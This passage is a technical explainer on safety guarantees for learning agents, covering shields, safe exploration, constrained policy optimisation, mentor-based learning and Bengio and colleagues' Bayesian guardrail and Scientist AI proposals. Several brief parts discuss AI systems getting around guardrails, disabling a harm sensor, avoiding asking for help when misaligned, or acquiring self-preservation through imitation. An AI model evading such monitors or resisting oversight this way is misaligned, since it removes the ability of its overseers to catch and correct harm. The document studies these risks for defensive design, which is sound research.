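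One precaution is to give the shield a range for each probability and have it use the worst value. With a range of 1% to 4%, the rover could take only one short leg, because two might carry a risk of 7.8%. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such ranges. To keep the calculation manageable, its shield ignores risk the agent has already taken, so it cannot guarantee a limit on the whole run. The agent may also reach a state where no action meets the threshold. Könighofer and colleagues recommend preparing a fallback for this, such as braking, landing or taking the safest action available. A range helps only if the true value lies inside it. A later section covers monitors that weigh several competing theories.

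The shield must also identify the agent's current state and the states that count as failures. For a drone near a building, this requires a map and a reliable position sensor. For a government, Berdoz and Wattenhofer have to assume that assessors can judge the complete state of a society and have preferences that never change. If the assessors overlook a kind of harm, the method can approve an action that causes it, however accurate the world model is.

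## What can be guaranteed while the agent is still learning?

A shield needs a model of the environment. Without one, an agent has to learn from experience which actions are dangerous, and some mistakes cannot be undone. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) argues that an agent with no prior knowledge cannot learn this safely. Suppose an agent has two buttons and doesn't know which is which. One earns a point every time, and the other leads to a trap, a state with no reward and no way out. If the agent presses button A first with probability p, it falls into the trap with probability p when A is the bad button and 1 − p when B is. At least one of these probabilities is 50% or more, so no learning method can keep the risk of the trap to 5% in both cases.

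A third button that does nothing would keep the agent safe, but pressing it would never reveal which of the other two is good.

Less deadly actions cause a similar problem. Suppose the rover's operators have no idea how often the short way causes a crash, and want to show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1%. This takes 299 short legs without a crash. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the rover has about a 95% chance of crashing before it completes them. At that rate, its 5% limit on the chance of a crash allows only five short legs, so collecting the evidence would be far more dangerous than the journey it is meant to justify.

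Most theories of learning assume this problem away. They measure success by regret, which is how much less total reward the agent earns than the best policy would. They aim for regret that grows more slowly than the number of steps, so that the average loss per step shrinks to zero. Kosoy explains that such results usually assume either that there are no traps or that the agent can start again after each run. Methods that explore at random eventually enter every trap they encounter. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out that under some definitions of regret, an agent in a trap can count as successful because it is compared only with what it could still achieve from there.

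A stronger guarantee needs extra knowledge, such as an initial estimate of the odds, a safe place to start, a simulator or a mentor. The methods below differ mainly in which of these they assume.

### Starting with an estimate of the odds

Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent an initial belief about where each action leads, which it updates as it explores. For each action in each state, the agent keeps a count αⱼ for every possible next state j. If α₀ is the sum of these counts, its belief about the probability pⱼ of reaching state j has

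mean = αⱼ / α₀

variance = αⱼ(α₀ − αⱼ) / (α₀²(α₀ + 1))

In a Dirichlet belief, the agent keeps a count αⱼ for each state j that an action could lead to, and adds 1 to αⱼ whenever the action leads to state j. The designers set the starting counts according to what they believed beforehand, using larger counts when they were more certain.

Suppose the rover's counts for a short leg are 1 for a crash and 99 for a safe arrival. The mean crash rate is 1%, with a standard deviation of about 0.99 percentage points. Cantelli's inequality turns these two numbers into a bound. Whatever the shape of the belief, the risk is at most

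Φ = mean + √(variance × C / (1 − C))

with probability at least C. For C = 95%, Φ is 5.3%. With counts of 10 and 990, the mean is the same but Φ falls to 2.4%. The inequality is cautious, since an exact calculation for the smaller counts gives 3.0% instead of 5.3%.

The agent applies this bound to the risk of failing within the next few steps. It calculates the mean risk by working backwards, assuming that it will take the safest available actions after the current one. It then estimates the variance from how much the risk would change if each transition probability changed slightly. This estimate is approximate, so the bound is too. C is a posterior probability, so it is only as trustworthy as the initial belief.

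The agent may take any action whose Φ is within the limit. If no action is, it takes the one with the lowest mean risk. The required C falls as the agent revisits a state, so it can eventually try actions it was unsure about.

Mitta and colleagues tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with a narrow bridge, where each move had a 4% chance of slipping in a random direction. The agent had five possible actions and could see danger two steps away. The table shows averages over ten agents.

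| Initial belief | Limit per action | Runs | Failures | Successful crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 1% | 1,500 | 417.9 | 506.0 |
| Uninformative | 33% | 500 | 54.2 | 404.3 |
| Vague | 1% | 500 | 0.5 | 384.6 |
| Accurate | 1% | 500 | 14.4 | 407.4 |
| Accurate | 0.33% | 500 | 1.1 | 421.3 |
| Ordinary learning with a penalty | None | 1,500 | 990.5 | 414.6 |

With an uninformative belief, the agent failed more often under the stricter limit (28% of runs, compared with 11%). It could not tell which actions near the water would satisfy the limit and rated them all too risky, so it chose one at random and then repeated it if nothing bad happened. In one square beside the water, it kept choosing to stay until it slipped in.

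The agent with the vague belief failed less often than the one with the accurate belief because it overestimated the danger. It initially believed that a move had a 6.25% chance of slipping in any particular wrong direction, when the true figure was 1%, so it kept further from the edge. The agent with the accurate belief failed in 2.9% of runs under a 1% limit. Its failure rate could exceed 1% because the limit covers only the next two steps and the agent gets a new allowance at every step, as in the renewal error.

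The results were weaker in a version of Pac-Man, where one agent that looked three steps ahead lost 68 of 275 runs and an unprotected learner lost all 1,500. In both tests, an agent that failed could start again, so even the better results only show how often an agent fails while learning, and that rate might be too high for a single expensive rover.

### Exploring outwards from a safe place

An agent can detect some dangers before they cause harm. For example, ground usually gets steeper before it becomes too steep, so a rover that can measure slopes can find where the danger begins without tipping over. In 2016, Matteo Turchetta, Felix Berkenkamp and Andreas Krause published a method that uses such measurements to explore an MDP, starting from a small set of states known to be safe. The agent assumes that safety changes smoothly between neighbouring states, and enters a new state only when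 its measurements imply that the state is safe.

Suppose the slope changes by at most 2 degrees per metre and the rover tips over above 30 degrees. If it is on a slope of 10 degrees, everywhere within 10 metres is safe. After driving 5 metres and measuring 14 degrees, it can add everywhere within 8 metres of its new position to the safe area. It also has to check that it can get back, because otherwise it might drive safely into a hollow and get stuck. Mitta and colleagues describe a 2012 method by Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel that defines safety as being able to return.

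The rover will never reach safe ground on the far side of a steep ridge, and a sudden cliff would violate the smoothness assumption. The method also needs a measurement that reveals danger in advance, so crash records alone would not be enough.

Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a similar method, which Plaut and Liaw developed in 2026, for an agent that has already learned a task and is now in use. At each step, the agent can follow its trained policy or abstain, which earns nothing but is safe. The trained policy earns a positive reward in the most familiar situation, and its reward changes only gradually as situations become less familiar. The agent follows the policy within a certain distance of that situation, except where it has evidence of losses, and abstains everywhere else. The distance is greater when the agent has more time to benefit from what it learns.

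Liaw and Plaut prove that the agent's average loss per step, compared with the best possible choices, shrinks to zero. The total loss may still keep growing, and the proof assumes each new situation is independent of the agent's earlier actions. The guarantee suits an agent that can tolerate some bad results while it learns, but it doesn't bound the risk of falling into a trap.

Abstaining can also help language models that use software tools. Plaut reports a test of 12 models on 144 simulated tasks, in which detailed instructions about when to quit raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered the average helpfulness score by only 0.03. But another language model gave the scores, and the experiment could not separate the effect of quitting from the effect of telling a model to be careful.

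### Keeping the average cost within a limit

Researchers who train neural networks usually constrain the expected cost. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and co-authors introduced in 2017, is designed to keep every policy within the limit throughout training. The algorithm runs the current policy and estimates how small changes to it would affect the average reward and cost. It then makes the change with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost is within the limit.

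These predictions get worse as the change gets larger. CPO therefore limits the average relative entropy between the new policy and the old one to a small number η. If the algorithm solves each step exactly, the new policy's average discounted cost is at most

d + √(2η) γε / (1 − γ)²

where d is the limit. To find ε, take the expected change in total cost when the new policy chooses one action and the old policy chooses the rest, and find the largest such change, up or down, in any state. With γ = 0.99, η = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the bound is d + 140. If no step can cost more than 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100 anyway, so the bound is useless in this case. In practice, the algorithm also relies on estimates from samples, which the bound does not cover.

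In 2019, OpenAI tested CPO on Safety Gym, a benchmark in which simulated robots must complete tasks while avoiding hazards. CPO exceeded its cost limit in nearly all tasks, which OpenAI attributed to approximation errors. Simpler Lagrangian methods, which adjust a penalty during training, ended training closer to the limit. But this penalty rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit, and the cost tends to swing above and below it. In 2020, Adam Stooke and co-authors reduced these swings by making the penalty also respond to how quickly the cost was changing. None of these methods guarantees that costs stay within the limit early in training.

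Stronger guarantees exist for problems small enough to analyse fully. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes two methods, from 2021 and 2024, that are guaranteed to satisfy constraints the agent does not know at the start. In both, the agent already has a policy that satisfies the constraints by a margin, regularly restarts, and observes the cost of its actions. It can therefore begin with the safe policy and depart from it only as its data allow. These methods offer no guarantee for problems without restarts, or for problems where the first sign of danger is a disaster.

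### Learning a chance constraint from a simulator

Even a method that always keeps the average cost within its limit can allow individual runs to go far over it. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, limit the probability of such runs. If cₜ is the cost at step t, they require

P(c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ

The learner doesn't know the transition probabilities, but it can use a simulator to sample the outcome of any action in any state. Lu and Yi's certificate reuses the same samples for all policies, so the learner doesn't have to test each one separately. This matters because the number of policies can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

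The certificate is a table of the probability of going over budget from state s, with budget b left, at step h. If the policy chooses action a, this probability is

q(s, b, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) q(s′, b′, h + 1)

where b′ is the budget left after paying for a. To keep the table finite, the learner ignores costs so far in the future that discounting makes them negligible, and sets aside a small part of the budget to cover them. It also rounds the starting budget down and every cost up. These approximations can make a policy look more dangerous than it is, but never safer.

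The learner then replaces the unknown probabilities P with the most damaging ones compatible with its samples. Probabilities are compatible if their relative entropy from the observed frequencies is below a threshold. With high probability, the true probabilities are compatible for every state and action at once, so the certificate, unlike a count of clean runs, is valid for any policy, even one the learner chose after looking at the samples.

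This protection needs a lot of data. Suppose there are 100 combinations of state and action, each with two possible outcomes, and the rover crashed in 10 of 1,000 simulated legs on the short way. At 95% confidence, Lu and Yi's threshold makes crash rates of up to 3.7% compatible with the data, so the certificate would allow only one short leg under a 5% limit. With 1,000 crashes in 100,000 legs, the highest compatible rate is 1.2%, and the certificate would allow four short legs.

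Leaving out constants and logarithms, the total number of samples needed is proportional to

(number of states) × (number of actions) × [1 / ((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1 / ((1 − γ)ρ²)]

Here ε is how far the policy's average return may fall short of the best, and ρ is a safety margin. The learned policy must meet the actual limit, but its return is compared with that of the best policy whose probability of violation is at least ρ below the limit. For γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, each term in the square brackets is 100,000. Halving ρ would quadruple the second term. Lu and Yi also prove that any method needs about this many samples in the worst case.

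They tested the method on a simulated electricity network with a battery, where the probability of too much overloading had to be at most 15%. With 5,000 samples for each combination of state and action, the method found the best policy in all 60 trials. A rival method limited the average overload to a level low enough to guarantee the 15% limit, but it returned no policy with 10,000 samples or fewer. If the true probabilities were known, the best policy under this stricter limit would earn only 0.2% less, so the new method's main advantage here was that it needed less data.

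The guarantee applies only to the final policy. Learning requires trying every action in the simulator, including fatal ones, which would be unacceptable with a real rover. Lu and Yi also assume that each action has only a few possible outcomes and that a planner can solve the final optimisation problem, which may be hard. Their second method, for randomised policies, needs no such planner and tests the policy it produces on new simulated runs. With a margin of 1% and 95% confidence, the test takes about 74,000 runs for a single constraint. The policy may be far from the best one, and if it fails the test, the method returns no policy.

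### Delegating to an advisor

An agent with an advisor can learn that an action is safe without trying it first. In Kosoy's version, the agent can hand any decision to the advisor and watch what the advisor does. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing an environment and how the advisor would behave there. The advisor must never take an action that reduces the reward achievable in the long run, and must have at least a small probability ε of taking the best action in each state.

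In the two-button example, the agent starts by delegating to the advisor. If the advisor presses A, A cannot be the trap, because the advisor would never press the trap. After this one request for help, the agent can safely press A by itself. It could not have learned which button was safe on its own without risking the trap.

With more hypotheses, the agent regularly picks one at random according to its posterior and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe. Otherwise, the agent delegates to the advisor. The agent also removes hypotheses whose posterior probability becomes very small, which has a slight chance of removing the true one.

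Kosoy's bounds depend on the planning horizon, which is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. Regret, as a share of the highest possible total reward, is at most proportional to (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations is at most proportional to (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on regret falls by a factor of 10 and the bound on delegations rises by a factor of 10. The number of hypotheses has a larger effect, since going from 10 to 1,000 multiplies both bounds by at least 1,000.

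Requiring that the advisor never lose any long-run value is very strict. If there is a small but constant danger of an accident, every delay reduces long-run value, so the advisor would already have to know the fastest way to remove the danger. A variant called catastrophe mitigation lets the advisor lose some value while the danger lasts. In one example, the danger ends when someone enters a secret code of n binary digits. The advisor can recognise the code but not find it, and would almost certainly have an accident while searching through all 2ⁿ possibilities. The agent starts with a short list of codes that includes the right one, enters each up to the last step and lets the advisor decide whether to confirm it. The agent's probability of an accident goes to zero as n grows, although the proven bound falls only in proportion to n^(−1/4). The agent can therefore be much safer than its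 advisor, but only because it started with the list.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

A finite list of hypotheses is unrealistic for an agent that never sees exactly the same situation twice. In their 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues rely instead on similarity between situations. At each step, every action has some unknown probability of avoiding catastrophe. Multiplying the probabilities for the actions the agent takes over T steps gives its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether, and the regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's. The agent never observes these probabilities and can only ask the mentor what to do.

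The main assumption, local generalization, is that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. If the mentor would take action π(x) in situation x, then taking π(x′) there instead changes the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most a constant L times the distance between x and x′. For example, a doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is probably suitable for a 3.1 mm spot. If the danger rises sharply just above 3 mm, the assumption fails unless the two spots are far apart in the agent's measure of distance.

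Similarity alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the agent asks for help in a shrinking share of steps, its worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning near-certain catastrophe even though the mentor is perfectly safe. In their construction, situations are points on a line divided into many sections. Each section has one perfectly safe action and one that is slightly dangerous, and the agent learns nothing about one section from advice about another. With a million steps, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and L = 1, the agent has to guess in at least 90% of steps, and half of its guesses are wrong. A wrong guess causes a catastrophe only once in 40,000 times on average, but with about 450,000 wrong guesses, the agent's chance of surviving is roughly 1 in 77,000.

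The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn from a limited number of examples. The agent then follows a standard learning algorithm and asks for help at random in a small share of steps. It also asks whenever the algorithm proposes an action that the mentor has not recommended in any sufficiently similar situation. The learning algorithm keeps the number of mistakes low, and the similarity test keeps each mistake from being very dangerous. As the number of steps grows, the regret and the share of steps in which the agent asks for help go to zero.

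In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended this result to MDPs with traps and no restarts. They showed that the agent's total reward falls short of the mentor's by an amount that grows more slowly than T. The agent's probability of falling into a trap that the mentor would avoid must therefore shrink to zero as T grows, because an agent with a fixed chance of falling into one early on would lose an amount proportional to T.

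These rates depend heavily on n, the number of dimensions in which situations can differ. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the 2025 bounds on the share of steps where the agent asks a question and on the average loss per step are both T^(−1/(2n+2)). After a million steps, the bound is about 3% for one dimension but 53% for ten. With ten dimensions, it would take 10²² steps to bring the bound down to 10%. An actual agent might do better than the bound, but for most realistic problems, the theorem shows only that an agent can learn safely with a mentor and doesn't give a useful estimate of how long that would take.

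### Pessimism about what has never happened

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter combine a mentor with a pessimistic agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). The agent has a posterior over many models of the world. It selects the most probable models until they make up a chosen share of the total probability, then follows the policy whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest.

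Suppose a valve has never been open. A model in which opening it ends all future reward fits the past as well as one in which opening it is harmless. An agent pessimistic enough to consider the first model will therefore leave the valve closed. Cohen and Hutter prove that, if the set of models is rich enough to include such possibilities, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. The designers do not need to list dangerous events, but the agent will also avoid new actions that would have been beneficial.

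The mentor can create a precedent by opening the valve. In the long run, the agent's expected reward is at least as high as the mentor's would be, and the probability that it defers to the mentor goes to zero. However, Plaut and colleagues (2025) class this among the results that compare the agent and the mentor only from the situation the agent has already reached. The agent is also an idealisation that ignores limits on computing power.

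### Does the mentor provide all the safety?

When the guarantee is that the agent will do almost as well as the mentor, these results largely just move the safety problem from the agent to the mentor. A mentor with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe at each step has about a 63% chance of causing one within a million steps, and an agent with no regret would be equally dangerous. In Cohen and Hutter's method, a mentor's mistake also becomes a precedent that the agent may follow. Plaut and colleagues (2024) accept this dependence on the mentor and suggest that it may be better to avoid an application altogether if no safe mentor is available.

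However, a safe mentor does not ensure a safe agent, as the example with 10,000 sections shows. The agent also has to apply the mentor's advice correctly to situations it did not ask about. Kosoy's agent relies on its advisor for safety but learns the skill by itself, so it can become far more skilful than the advisor. For example, if every action is safe, an advisor that acts at random meets the requirements, and the agent still learns to act almost optimally.

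The experimental evidence so far on whether agents can recognise unfamiliar situations is discouraging. Plaut describes tests on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent ask for help and compared several methods for deciding when to ask. Some of the more sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking at random. One of the two best methods asked with a fixed probability at every step, so the longer the agent went without finding the coin, the more likely it was to have asked. This worked because running to the wall did no harm. If the wall had been deadly, the agent would often have asked too late.

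The mentor's job would also be harder in practice than it is in the theorems. Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor follows a fixed policy, but a human mentor's answers may change from day to day. The agent asks mainly about unfamiliar situations, and the mentor may find those difficult too. Plaut adds that an agent with the wrong goals would probably avoid asking, so he proposes using the method to train agents rather than to catch misbehaviour afterwards. People also take time to answer. A self-driving car that asks its driver for help at high speed needs something safe to do for the next few seconds, and in heavy traffic even braking may not be safe.

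## Can harm be bounded when several theories fit the evidence?

Suppose the rover has to cross a dry lake bed, and two theories fit everything its operators have measured. If the crust is thick, the crossing has a 0.1% chance of ending in a crash. If the crust is thin, the chance is 60%. The operators' posterior gives the thick crust 95% and the thin crust 5%, so the average chance of a crash is

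0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 60% = 3.1%

This is within their 5% limit. A more cautious operator would use the 60% figure, because a thin crust is unlikely but quite possible.

If the posterior is well calibrated, the average correctly predicts how often crashes would happen over many unrelated decisions like this one. But these crossings all share one lake bed. If its crust is thin, every crossing has a 60% chance of a crash, and a monitor that reported 3.1% would understate the risk by a factor of 19. This problem doesn't arise for a shield that works from one known model, because that model gives only one crash probability for each crossing.

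In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for conditions under which a cautious estimate is an upper bound on the true probability of harm. If one of several theories is correct, the highest estimate among them can't be lower than the correct theory's estimate, even if nobody knows which theory is correct. However, a large set of theories will usually include one that predicts disaster from any action, so a useful bound needs a rule for which theories are plausible enough to count.

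### The cautious but plausible theory

Each theory starts with a prior probability, which is its weight before any data arrive. Its posterior is proportional to this prior multiplied by the probability that the theory gave to the data. For independent data, the rule is to pick the theory with the highest value of

posterior × predicted probability of harm

For the lake bed, this is 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.00095 for the thick crust and 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 for the thin one. The rule picks the thin crust, and the estimate is 60%.

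Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, after some number of observations the chosen theory's estimate of the probability of harm is never below the true probability. Their proof requires that the observations be independent draws from one unchanging distribution, that no two theories predict the same distribution, and that the true theory have a prior above zero.

The proof relies on the true theory eventually having the highest posterior. Let P be a theory's posterior and h its estimate of harm. If the rule picks theory c when the true theory is t, then P(c) × h(c) is at least P(t) × h(t). Once t has the highest posterior, P(c) is no larger than P(t), so h(c) is at least h(t).

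Before that point, the rule can badly underestimate the risk. Suppose the true theory has a posterior of 1% and predicts a 90% chance of harm, while a false theory has a posterior of 99% and predicts a 2% chance. Multiplying each posterior by its predicted chance of harm gives 0.009 for the true theory and 0.0198 for the false one, so the rule picks the false theory and gives an estimate of 2%.

The speed of learning depends on how different the theories' predictions are, though the theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed. On average, each observation raises the logarithm of the odds in favour of the true theory by the relative entropy between the two theories' predictions. If a short leg has a 1% chance of a crash on gravel and a 4% chance on sand, a rover on gravel needs about 277 short legs to multiply the odds of gravel against sand by 100.

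### When the data depend on the agent

An agent's observations are rarely independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. The true theory may then never have the highest posterior, but Bengio and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its posterior never drops below δ times its prior. If the prior is 10% and δ is 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that the posterior never drops below 0.5%.

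This follows from Ville's inequality, the theorem behind the certificates for fixed policies. Observations can count against the true theory, but they are improbable under that theory, so the reciprocal of its posterior never rises on average. In the example, the reciprocal would have to grow twentyfold, from 10 to 200, and by the inequality the chance of that is at most 1 in 20.

This bound is close to the best possible. Suppose the true theory gives the first observation a probability of 5%, its only rival gives it 100%, and the two make identical predictions from then on. If that observation occurs, the true theory's probability falls from a prior of 10% to 0.55% and stays there.

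The guardrail therefore has to account for every theory that still has a reasonable share of the posterior. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and shortlists each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is on the shortlist at every step. The highest probability of harm that any shortlisted theory assigns to an action is then an upper bound on the true probability, for every action the agent might consider.

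With a prior of 10% and δ of 5%, α has to be just under 0.5%. The thin-crust theory's posterior is well above this cutoff, so the bound for the lake bed is 60%. A third theory, in which a hidden sinkhole makes a crash certain, would be excluded if its posterior were 0.1%. With a small enough α, it would be included, and the bound would be 100%.

Another bound, which needs no shortlist, is the highest product of posterior and harm probability, divided by δ times the true theory's prior. For the lake bed this gives 0.03 / 0.005, or 600%, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 100%.

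The shortlist can also protect against faulty records of harm. Suppose "harm" means damage to the rover in one theory and a report of damage from the sensor in another. While the sensor works, the two theories predict the same data, so no amount of evidence can separate them. If α is small enough, both stay on the shortlist. If disabling the sensor also counts as harm under the theory about real damage, the guardrail can block the agent's first attempt to disable it.

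The bound covers one action at a time, so operators with a limit on the whole run have to divide that limit among the actions. If the guardrail allows only actions with a bound of at most C, the chance of harm over 25 actions is at most 25C + δ, where δ is an upper limit on the chance that the true theory is ever missing from the shortlist. A total limit of 5% could be split into 1% for δ and 0.16% for each action.

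### A test with exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tried these rules in a game with ten slot machines. Each machine has some of ten possible features, which the agent can see, and a hidden list determines which features count toward the reward. A machine's average reward is the number of its features on that list, and each play adds random noise. If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends. The threshold is roughly the average reward of a typical game's best machine, so the machines with the highest average rewards are also the most likely to explode.

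The agent starts by treating all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible hidden lists as equally likely. Each game lasts up to 25 plays. A guardrail blocks any play whose estimated chance of an explosion exceeds a limit C, and the game ends early if the guardrail blocks all ten machines. The researchers ran 10,000 games with each of several guardrails.

A guardrail that already knew the hidden list prevented nearly all explosions when C was small. With C at 10%, explosions were common even though its estimates were perfect, because a 10% risk on each of 25 plays gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion. A guardrail that used the average over all theories also prevented explosions when C was small and allowed many when C was larger, but the agent generally earned less with it.

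The results for the shortlist depended heavily on α. When α was close to 1, the guardrail blocked little and explosions were frequent. When α was close to 0, it blocked nearly everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. At values in between, it performed about as well as the average, sometimes slightly better, sometimes slightly worse. The rule for independent data, which isn't valid in this game, was about as restrictive as the shortlist with a low α.

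This test shows no clear advantage for the cautious rule over the simple average. The settings that worked reasonably well were probably outside the theorem's guarantee. With 1,024 equally likely theories, 95% confidence requires α to be below about 0.00005, and the theorem guarantees nothing once α exceeds about 0.001.

The researchers also checked how often the shortlist's estimate was at least as high as the true risk. With a large α, it was at least that high much more often than the theorem requires, but mostly for plays that were not very dangerous. For plays with a true risk of 50%, it was usually too low. An operator who looked only at the overall frequency could therefore miss the underestimates that matter most.

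### The Scientist AI guardrail

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) includes the idea in a proposal for a complete AI system, a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts events but has no goals of its own. One part of the system generates theories of cause and effect in proportion to their posterior probabilities. The other part is a neural network that answers questions by averaging over those theories.

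The Scientist AI has been proposed as a guardrail on other AI systems, including ones that pursue goals. When such a system proposes an action, the Scientist AI generates plausible interpretations of the safety rules, estimates the probability that the action would violate at least one of them, and blocks the action if this probability is too high. A second copy can check the Scientist AI's own answers in the same way, for example to stop it from helping someone design a weapon.

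Bengio and colleagues suggest adapting existing language models for this purpose at first, but eventually training the system from scratch, because a model that learns to imitate people may also acquire human goals such as self-preservation. They add that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it checks, since a more capable system could find ways around it.

The 2025 paper proves no theorem, and it is not entirely clear about which number the guardrail should use. It recommends averaging over theories to avoid overconfidence, but also blocking an action that is harmful under any reasonable interpretation of the safety goals. With a 5% limit, averaging would let the rover cross the lake bed, but a rule based on the worst plausible theory would not.

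### Withholding an answer

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal safety argument for the part that makes predictions. The proposed predictor would be trained to give answers as close as possible to the posterior. Its training data separate facts from claims, so a sentence X on a website is recorded as "this source stated X" instead of "X", and the predictor must estimate how likely X is to be true.

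Answers can cause harm too, so a guardrail checks each one before release. It uses log-odds, defined as ln(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p. The guardrail uses the predictor to compare the log-odds of a specified harm if the system releases the answer with the log-odds if it gives no answer. The system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by a set amount or more.

This rule measures relative changes. Raising the chance of harm from one in a million to two in a million increases the log-odds by about 0.69, and so does raising it from 50% to 67%. A fixed threshold can therefore block a tiny increase in a rare harm and allow a large increase in a common one. The rule also assumes that giving no answer is safe. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where silence is dangerous, as it might be in an emergency, need a separate analysis.

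Small increases can also add up. If the threshold is 0.1 and the effects of 100 answers accumulate, the log-odds could rise by almost 10, which would raise a one-in-a-million risk to about 2%. The safety argument must therefore also assume that a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the total increase over the whole deployment below a chosen level. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing this total between answers, much as a planner divides a risk budget between steps.

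### The 2026 safety theorem

The main theorem of the 2026 paper limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor is dangerous if, over the whole deployment, using it behind its own guardrail raises the log-odds of the specified harm by more than the chosen level compared with never answering. The exact posterior determines how large that increase is.

Training starts from a random predictor and reduces its loss, a measure of how far its answers are from the posterior. The theorem sorts predictors into bands of similar loss and defines two quantities:

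- R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, under the random starting distribution.
- C is the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band.

At every stage of training,

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

The bound holds because the share of dangerous predictors after training is at most C × R within each band, so the average over all bands can't be higher. For example, if at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in each band and training raises this share by at most a factor of 1,000, the chance of a dangerous result is at most one in a million.

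Those figures are invented, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute C or R directly in practice. The case for safety therefore depends on their arguments that both are small.

They argue that R is small for harms that require many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is serious damage to 100 initially healthy users. The guardrail might have to approve 100 harmful messages to each user, or 10,000 errors in total. If 1% of predictors made each error, independently of the others, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all.

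The theorem doesn't assume this independence, and assuming it would be dangerous. One mistaken belief, such as that flattery never harms anyone, could cause all 10,000 errors, just as one fire can destroy three safety valves. The paper argues that the errors must still fit a narrow pattern, but it does not show this for any specific case.

The argument that C is small requires that training never reward or select a predictor because of what its answers would cause once people use them. This rules out both reinforcement learning from real-world results and choosing between versions of the predictor by their performance after release. Training could then favour dangerous predictors only by accident, for instance if they happened to share a feature that makes them easier to find.

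Under a formal version of this requirement, training must work the same way if someone swaps future outcomes that the prior treats as equivalent. In one example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the predictions influence its direction. A predictor with this symmetry cannot steer the number to +10 from wherever it is, because it would have to treat −10 the same way. It could still hold the number at 0, which the symmetry leaves unchanged.

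Researchers could disprove a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band. Finding none would be much weaker evidence for it, especially since random predictors almost never have a loss as low as a trained one. For readers who doubt the argument about C, the paper offers a simpler result. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, so it becomes as safe as a guardrail that uses the posterior exactly.

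The 2026 theorem's guarantee is relative to the posterior. Even if the crust of the lake bed is thin, the exact posterior gives a 3.1% chance of a crash, and an answer based on that figure counts as honest. The theorem excludes harm from honest mistakes due to too little data or computing power, harm from people who misuse accurate predictions, hostile queries, agents that use the predictor as a component, and groups of predictors that interact. The 2024 theorem bounds the true probability of harm, but it assumes exact posteriors and doesn't cover how to train a system that could supply them.

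### If the true theory is missing

The 2024 guarantees fail if the true theory has a prior of zero. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a fair coin and an agent that considers only two theories, such as a 60% chance of heads and a 40% chance of heads. Each head multiplies the odds of the first theory by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so its posterior probability swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1 forever. If both theories treat a bet as harmless but it is dangerous with a fair coin, choosing the more cautious theory doesn't help.

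The proposed answer is to consider a very wide range of theories. The 2026 paper allows any model of cause and effect that someone could write in words, mathematics or computer code, which should cover every known scientific model. Shorter theories get higher prior probabilities, and in the 2025 proposal each extra bit of length halves the prior.

A wide range of theories makes the bound much more conservative. If the true theory takes 100 bits to write down, its prior is about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and 95% confidence requires α to be below 4 × 10⁻³². The shortlist could then include a vast number of strange theories, some of which predict disaster. Nobody knows the true theory's prior in advance, so the operators can't be sure that any α is small enough. Bengio and colleagues hope that later work can use partial theories that would describe the lake bed but not the rest of the world.

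### The cost of computing posteriors

No computer can calculate the posterior of every theory for even a moderately complex problem. The proposed solution is to train a neural network to estimate posteriors, so that most of the computation happens once, during training, and each estimate is then quick. Bengio and colleagues report that such methods have worked for short theories in specific fields, but that nobody has shown they work at the scale of the largest AI systems.

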